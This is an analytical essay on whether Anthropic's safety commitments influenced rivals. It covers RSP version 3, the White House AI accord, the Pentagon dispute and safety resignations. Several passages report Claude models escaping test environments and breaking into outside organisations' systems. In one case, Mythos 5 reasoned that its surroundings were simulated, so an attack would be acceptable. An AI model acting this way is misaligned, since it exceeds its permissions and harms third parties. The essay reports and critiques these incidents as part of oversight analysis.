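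In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

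This is a serious problem for the claim that careful companies make AI safe. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so the reason METR found most convincing will weaken as it succeeds. Anthropic's place at the frontier is supposed to make safety work possible, but that work has not yet produced safeguards that a friendly outsider would rely on. It still may, and a company that did no such work would be worse off when its models improved.

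The October review was fairly light. METR wrote it from Anthropic's internal report alone, under older terms that let the company veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. The embedded team's results followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

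The public would probably not have learned this without the access that Anthropic gave. But readers can't judge most of the reasoning for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be right, and if so, it is a drawback of being at the frontier, since evidence that would let outsiders check a leading company's safety could also help its rivals catch up.

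Anthropic discloses a good deal that embarrasses it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the company's August report, which include sections on lapses such as leaving agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored and training directly on misaligned behaviour. Critics of the company get some of their best material from its reports. A rival that published less would look safer to a casual reader, which is one reason the law may need to require such reports.

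### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

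1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements, and includes no penalties or limits on the speed of AI development. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. The accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but in Gan's model they don't change the companies' reasons to race.

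Anthropic probably influenced the third layer. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators weeks earlier, and he cites the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. But the steps differ greatly, because a company can satisfy the accord with an outside auditor who has much less access than an employee. When OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators in November, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord may therefore have given OpenAI a respectable way to do less than it had promised, although it also brought in companies such as Meta and xAI that had made no such pledge.

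The accord would very likely have existed without Anthropic. Basu describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, to which several companies, including Anthropic, had contributed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The White House also wanted an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but they disagreed about how much remained to be done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said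 the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress comes to share Sacks's view, Anthropic will have helped to postpone the legislation it says it wants by signing the accord. If the companies' audits find serious problems and the public hears about them, the accord could instead make that legislation easier to pass.

### A rival's own disclosure

OpenAI has since published its models' pretraining loss, which Anthropic had not asked it to do. The figures, released on 22 November, measure how well the models predict text, and Zarkesh called them an olive branch. They gave outsiders evidence about the speed of the race that only a frontier company could have released. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign" while criticising OpenAI's agreements with evaluators.

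Defenders of Anthropic can answer that Amodei's call for pacing helped create the climate in which OpenAI acted. The timing fits, since the disclosure came about two months later. But OpenAI had also had a bad summer, and it had commercial reasons to favour a measure on which it might do well. Its decision makes it harder to assume that every safety practice at a rival began with Anthropic's example. Some of the practices Anthropic credits to its own influence may be ones that any large AI company would adopt once its models started to frighten it.

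## Which commitments have safety-focused developers loosened, and did rivals follow?

Companies can drop safety commitments as well as adopt them. It happened at two developers that were worrying about AI's dangers before Anthropic existed.

When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, the founders set conditions. Google agreed to create an ethics board, and *Time* magazine later reported that it had also agreed never to use the lab's technology for military purposes or surveillance. Google never publicly named the board's members. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and led it into the sale, co-wrote the explanation, which cited global competition and argued that democracies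 should lead in AI. The founders had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the lab, because they had little left to withhold.

OpenAI made a bolder promise in its charter of April 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AI able to do most economically valuable work, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals qualified, and it has never announced that one did. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, would be an obvious candidate, yet the two companies compete more intensely than before. OpenAI could keep competing without publicly deleting its promise, as Google had to.

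### From near the frontier to the front

Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier has changed considerably since 2021, but the evidence is weaker for the early changes than for the later ones.

| Date | Anthropic's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Unsure whether to work on capabilities at all | Zarkesh's account, second-hand |
| October 2022 | Would build leading models but release only second-best ones | The writer Gwern Branwen's memory of talking to Amodei |
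| March 2023 | Wanted to study models near the frontier without speeding up progress | Its published statement of its views on safety |
| April 2023 | Suggested that whoever trained the best models of 2025–26 might be impossible to catch | A pitch to investors, obtained by TechCrunch |
| March 2024 | Presented Claude 3 Opus as better than its peers on most common tests | Its announcement of the model |
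| February 2026 | Feared that falling behind would end its ability to do safety research | Version 3 of its RSP |
| October 2026 | Called the race to the top far more effective from the frontier | Amodei's reply to Calvin |

Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so the account of the company's early doubts must come from colleagues. Zarkesh was at the company for the last step, the push towards self-improving AI.

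The most serious accusation is that Anthropic broke a promise not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed it had such a policy, and Branwen got the same impression. Some employees later said that not advancing the frontier had only been a priority at the time. Nobody seems to have produced a document containing the promise. The documents do show a change of strategy. A month after saying it didn't want to speed up progress, Anthropic was pitching investors on the prospect of a lead that others couldn't close, which suggests that the change was less gradual than Zarkesh's account implies.

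Amodei told Calvin that much of what he criticised followed from a theory Anthropic had "held for many years". The idea of setting an example may well be that old, but in 2023 Anthropic justified building large models mainly by the need to study them, which requires being near the frontier but not leading it.

### What the RSP promised and what replaced it

The pause promised in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy applied to development as well as deployment. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

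The commitment always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research group GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

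Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before | Since version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the exception for rivals | Delay in two specified situations |
| Stopping the most capable states from stealing a model | Part of the safeguards for a later level | A recommendation for the industry |
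| AI that automates research | Make a case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

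Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, which it describes in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good.

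Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that case. Making restraint depend on others can be reasonable, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep each other to a slower pace by being ready to race. But those firms can see what their rivals do, either immediately or after a delay. The second promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about all its competitors, and companies rarely reveal that much.

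The new policy also has a procedure for the argument that someone worse would otherwise build the technology. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems would pose much of that risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report that says so. The Trust is a body that appoints some of the directors. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually, but the policy still allows Anthropic to proceed at a level of risk it considers high.

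### Learning or drifting?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't keep the total risk low. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admits in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had become less interested in safety rules. According to the research organisation RAND, no one could yet achieve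 the strongest level of security against theft. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Version 3 looks like both learning and drift by Barkett and colleagues' test, because it responds to new information about safety as well as to competitors. The newly discovered problems with the tests are a reason to change what triggers a pause, for instance by requiring one whenever the company can't show that the risk is low. But Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause because of competition.

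Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, and they value the new reports for also covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also think a pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, and that reporting high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. If the problem is that companies can't act alone, they add, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

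Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the old rule, but says that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements between labs harder. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion of the change, recalled that Anthropic employees had certainly not described the commitment as depending on what other companies did. If so, the document contained the exception, but staff gave people the impression of a firmer commitment. In a second post, Mowshowitz writes that nothing in version 3 is a commitment, which is too strong because Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections and to delay in the two situations above.

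Smaller changes have attracted less attention. In May 2025, about a week before it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security rules did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's list of the policy's versions shows three more revisions between April and May 2026, and a fourth had followed by July. Frequent revision lets a company fix mistakes, but it also makes it easier to drop a promise without many people noticing.

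### A second framework and a letter to Congress

Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause was one of Calvin's nine charges. Amodei dismissed the four about chips, computing power and automated research as ordinary business. He defended both the new RSP and a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin had complained that the framework made Anthropic the first company to write a weaker alternative to its main safety policy, and that it contained nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

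Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with laws such as SB 53, which fines developers that break their published policies. If only the framework counts under those laws, Anthropic presumably runs much less legal risk when it misses the more ambitious goals in its RSP. Amodei has a point about flexibility, since a company that could be fined for missing any public goal would set fewer. But SB 53 achieves less than it seems to, because making voluntary promises binding also gives companies a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents the law covers.

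According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three matters better, including the remark about doing safety from second place and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models hacked outside companies during testing. The letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the test environment, not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Calvin says the company later walked back that explanation.

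The letter was apparently Anthropic's reply to Representative Greg Casar, who had asked on 10 August 2026 for details of three incidents (Casar, 2026). Anthropic answered two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld its logs and hadn't fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had left their permitted environment in the past year. By Anthropic's account, the first incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, the model Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they were simulated.

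The misconfiguration was real, and a model that treats its situation as a simulation isn't clearly pursuing harmful goals. But a model that can reason its way past a correct warning is worrying, whatever the cause. Part of the case for staying at the frontier is that Anthropic can tell lawmakers frankly what its models do. Given the chance to do that here, it chose the mildest explanation available.

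### The leaked bill

The last charge concerned the federal bill Anthropic had drafted. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws until strict federal standards were in place, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026). In a framework published that month, Anthropic asked for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, as Quartz (2026) reported. The draft bill was supposed to turn this framework into law.

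Anthropic's draft bill set a high bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal court to act. A model that breaks into a few companies' computers, as several did over the summer, might not meet that test.

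Anthony Cimino of Anthropic answered that the thresholds came from existing California law, and that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He compared this power to emergency orders for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information from inside a lab might be an evaluator the lab had chosen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal. He thought the draft might make it harder to block a dangerous model.

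The push to override state laws predated Anthropic's June framework. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described the override in far more detail than the safety tests. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described a House draft with a similar provision the same month. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't restrain the states. So Anthropic made a concession to stay in the negotiation before anyone had publicly offered it a strong federal standard in return. Massachusetts made the same mistake when it accepted Microsoft's format a month before the vote.

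The leaked bill drew immediate criticism. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the same day that Anthropic would rewrite part of the text. The company said it would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the draft's language on state law was too broad. He also said the company's position on regulation had not changed, and promised to take part in the lobbying himself.

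If that's right, the draft was a management failure rather than a change of policy. The failure is still serious, because Anthropic says influence over legislation is one of the main things it gains from its position, and its chief executive hadn't read the text the company was giving to Congress.

### Which way the exceptions spread

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI's best-known escape clause predates version 3, so it is not an example of this.

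| Date | Developer | When rivals' behaviour could loosen its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | If a rival is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
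| February 2026 | Anthropic | The costliest safeguards become recommendations for the industry |

OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This clause came ten months before Version 3, so Version 3 can't have caused it.

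Anthropic's older exception might have influenced OpenAI's clause. The exception was six months old when OpenAI published its clause, and the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* had quoted the footnote containing the exception. Anthropic's version was also looser in one respect, because it only required a rival to be on track to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI's applied after a release. But OpenAI could have got the idea elsewhere. Supporters of such policies had advised companies to include escape clauses in case a less careful developer was close to overtaking them, and METR had suggested wording. This shared advice, and the competition all three companies faced, explain the sequence at least as well as imitation does.

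By April 2025, all three developers had made their restraint depend partly on what others did. The third version of Anthropic's policy moved this exception from a footnote to the centre. Under the old rules, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them if its rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. If nobody makes a decision, the safeguards therefore stay weaker than they would have under the old rules.

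Since then, no large rival seems to have cited version 3 as its reason for loosening a policy. That's only mildly reassuring, because ten months is a short time and a company can relax a promise without saying why.

### Words and conduct

Williams and Freund point out that none of Anthropic's existing safeguards became weaker in February 2026. Over the following months the company held back its Mythos models, postponed a training run and let METR review its risk reports before its policy required any outside review. In those respects it behaved more cautiously after weakening its promise than it had under the stronger one, which never led it to announce a pause. But Zarkesh says Anthropic had decided to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store business customers' data, then reversed the decision under competitive pressure. Stored records presumably make misuse easier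 to detect.

Rivals haven't simply become less careful either. According to Casar, OpenAI isolated the research model at the centre of its own incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. No published promise seems to have required this. Casar asked whether Anthropic would do the same, whereas the usual question is whether rivals will follow Anthropic.

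Still, a rival deciding whether to slow down learns little from a delay that Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

People still expect safety-focused developers to keep their word. They held it against Anthropic when it dropped its commitment and when its bill leaked, and the company backed down on the bill within days. The expectation that a developer will pause on its own when its safeguards aren't ready is much weaker. Williams and Freund were sorry to see Anthropic drop that commitment, but they were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to keep it.

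## What has come of refusing and resigning at AI companies?

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the company's limits on military use of Claude, but this time Anthropic refused.

### The defence department's demand

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contract still ruled out two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Open Magazine's *The Claude War* puts the contract at $200 million. In January Hegseth had told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That wording could permit uses Anthropic wanted to prevent, because US law doesn't ban weapons that choose their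 own targets, and agencies can buy some kinds of data about Americans without a warrant.

The department also had a reasonable complaint, because a military that relies on a supplier's software won't want the supplier deciding mid-operation what the software may do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing military operation.

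The government could reasonably have bought from another company, but it went much further. After Anthropic refused on 26 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The label kept Claude out of the department's own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

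OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026), about seven months after the removal order. The difficulty of replacing Claude did not make the department give way.

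### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order, then ruled for the company in August, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 act on government supply-chain security.

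| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why the department acted | To make an example of a company that had criticised it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Whether Claude was a security risk | The department had no real basis for fearing sabotage | The department had "ample support" for finding a risk |
| Result | Illegal retaliation | Lawful exclusion, by two votes to one |

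On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. By 20 November they had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of the department's systems going into December.

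Anthropic argues that the September ruling puts other American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but if it is right, its lawsuit has so far made refusal more dangerous for everyone, because before the ruling suppliers could hope that judges would reject this use of the 2018 act.

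### Did anyone else take up the limits?

OpenAI said its contract with the defence department ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and it tightened the surveillance wording a few days later, after criticism. But the contract also let the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had rejected. How much OpenAI's limits restrain the department depends on which part of the contract prevails when the two conflict, and outsiders may never learn that. No other frontier company seems to have given up a defence contract over these uses.

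Anthropic's refusal may have made it awkward for OpenAI to sign without mentioning surveillance or weapons. But the department still had a capable model, and it now has suppliers that accept its terms. Like Mozilla with H.264, Anthropic refused something its largest competitors were willing to provide.

A smaller company would have struggled to hold out. The $200 million contract was minor for Anthropic, which by September was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Anthropic could also pay for two lawsuits and had plenty of customers with no connection to the military. A start-up that depended on defence work would probably have had to accept the clause or close. A small company that had never sold to the military could have refused without losing anything, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did over weak encryption, but hardly anyone would have noticed, whereas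 Anthropic's size made its refusal famous. Even so, the department would not have had to negotiate unless OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused too.

After the refusal, Anthropic kept its place in other negotiations with the same administration. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, it signed the White House accord on AI safety. A company can turn down the terms the government proposes as a customer, but it can't lawfully refuse a legal order. In June the government had used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, but it obeyed and switched both models off for all customers, as Thompson recounts.

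### The founders leave OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he and several senior colleagues resigned to start Anthropic in 2021. They said little in public about why. Years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said they hadn't felt OpenAI's leadership was taking their concerns seriously. He called the period since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company.

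Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is a weak experiment, because each company keeps changing what the other does. They compete for the same staff and customers, and they promised to admit embedded evaluators on the same day. We can trace Anthropic's existence to its founders' departure from OpenAI, along with everything the company has done since, good and bad. That includes adding competition to the AI race, which Anthropic's influence has to make up for if the departure is to have done more good than harm.

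### Two departures in 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

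OpenAI broke up Leike's team, whose other leader had also just left, and moved its work elsewhere in the company. It announced a new safety committee of its board less than two weeks after Leike's post. But OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model and dealing with several other controversies, so the dates don't show that Leike was the reason for the committee. Leike gave up an influential job but was working at Anthropic before the end of the month. The main effect we can trace is that a leading safety researcher moved from one frontier company to another.

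Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

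In May the news site Vox published the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days the company told former employees that it would not take away their shares and would release most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Some of the credit belongs to the reporter and the people who leaked the documents, but there is little doubt that Kokotajlo's refusal contributed, because OpenAI withdrew the threat he had defied.

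Kokotajlo's effect on the law is much less certain. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking the companies to drop such agreements and protect staff who raise concerns. California's SB 53 later gave whistleblowers some protection. But Senator Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which also included whistleblower protections, two months before Kokotajlo resigned.

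Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of Gan's numbers. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules for slowing AI development. It came after a July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for such a slowdown. Kokotajlo could hardly have published such detailed proposals for restraining OpenAI while he worked there.

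### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

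He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he objected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners, and that staff sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. Zarkesh's letter later made much the same complaint.

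Two of Coxon's former colleagues soon backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both men were responding to Coxon's resignation, and their statements made it much harder to dismiss him as a newcomer who had misunderstood the company.

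Other effects are harder to establish. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators together behind a bill on safety testing, but gives no evidence beyond the order of events. Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development, was already working on legislation. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing in October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). The invitation shows that he had gained an audience, but the council was already considering a set of AI bills, so it isn't evidence that he changed a law.

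Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. Trent (2026), who regards Anthropic's warnings as a form of marketing, wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "the timing was not subtle." But Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and Anthropic had endorsed it, citing research the company had published the month before (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Mowshowitz's blog). He therefore held the position before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected when the essay appeared or how urgent it sounded, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

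The day after the essay came out, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had written that the companies might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out.

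By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public opinion, which had turned against AI companies' data centres early in 2026. He adds that when enough people repeat a claim, others come to believe it from hearing it so often, whether or not it is true. Coxon's large audience is therefore weak evidence that he was right and no evidence that he changed what companies do.

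Kokotajlo's departure was much less famous than Coxon's but got a clearer result. He had objected to one clause, which OpenAI could delete in a week and could not defend once the public had read it, whereas Coxon objected to the AI race itself, which no single company can stop.

### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Leike's co-leader on Superalignment, also left in May 2024. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. With no products to sell, it would not have to rush its research to meet a launch date.

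The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, so investors will fund an attempt like this even when it has no sales. They may be less patient than the plan requires. One of the three founders left for Meta that summer, and by late 2025 Sutskever sounded less sure about waiting, partly because he thought people had to see powerful AI before they could take it seriously.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether its approach is safer, because it has published very little. It also gives up most of the influence that Anthropic claims, since rivals can't copy practices they can't see and it has no customers to lose. It didn't sign the White House accord. Its secrecy could also make the joint pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe harder to sustain, because a company that never releases a model gives its rivals very little information.

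### Who takes the empty chair?

People who stay often say that if they resigned, someone who cares less would get the job. How much that matters depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, and a less worried successor would probably do it at about the same speed, so his departure did little harm even if Anthropic filled the post at once. The argument for staying is much stronger for someone like Leike, who could argue for computing power and for delay. It is stronger still when many such people leave together, because those who remain set the company's habits. The Norwegian committee had the same problem when it lost thirteen of its critics.

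The usual reply is that people who leave are free to speak, but OpenAI's old contracts show that this freedom isn't automatic and that a company may be willing to pay for silence. People can also sometimes speak out without leaving. Hubinger and Marks criticised the race while working for Anthropic, and more than a thousand people signed the July letter without resigning. But employees who speak out depend on their employer's tolerance, and many own shares that could lose value because of what they say. They may also fall into Thomson's effectiveness trap.

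Someone who has left doesn't face those pressures, but gradually knows less about what the company is doing. A former employee also can't threaten to resign again. The EFF had the same difficulty after it walked out of the W3C. Coxon's warning had more effect because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it from inside the company, and they might not have spoken so plainly that week if Coxon had stayed.
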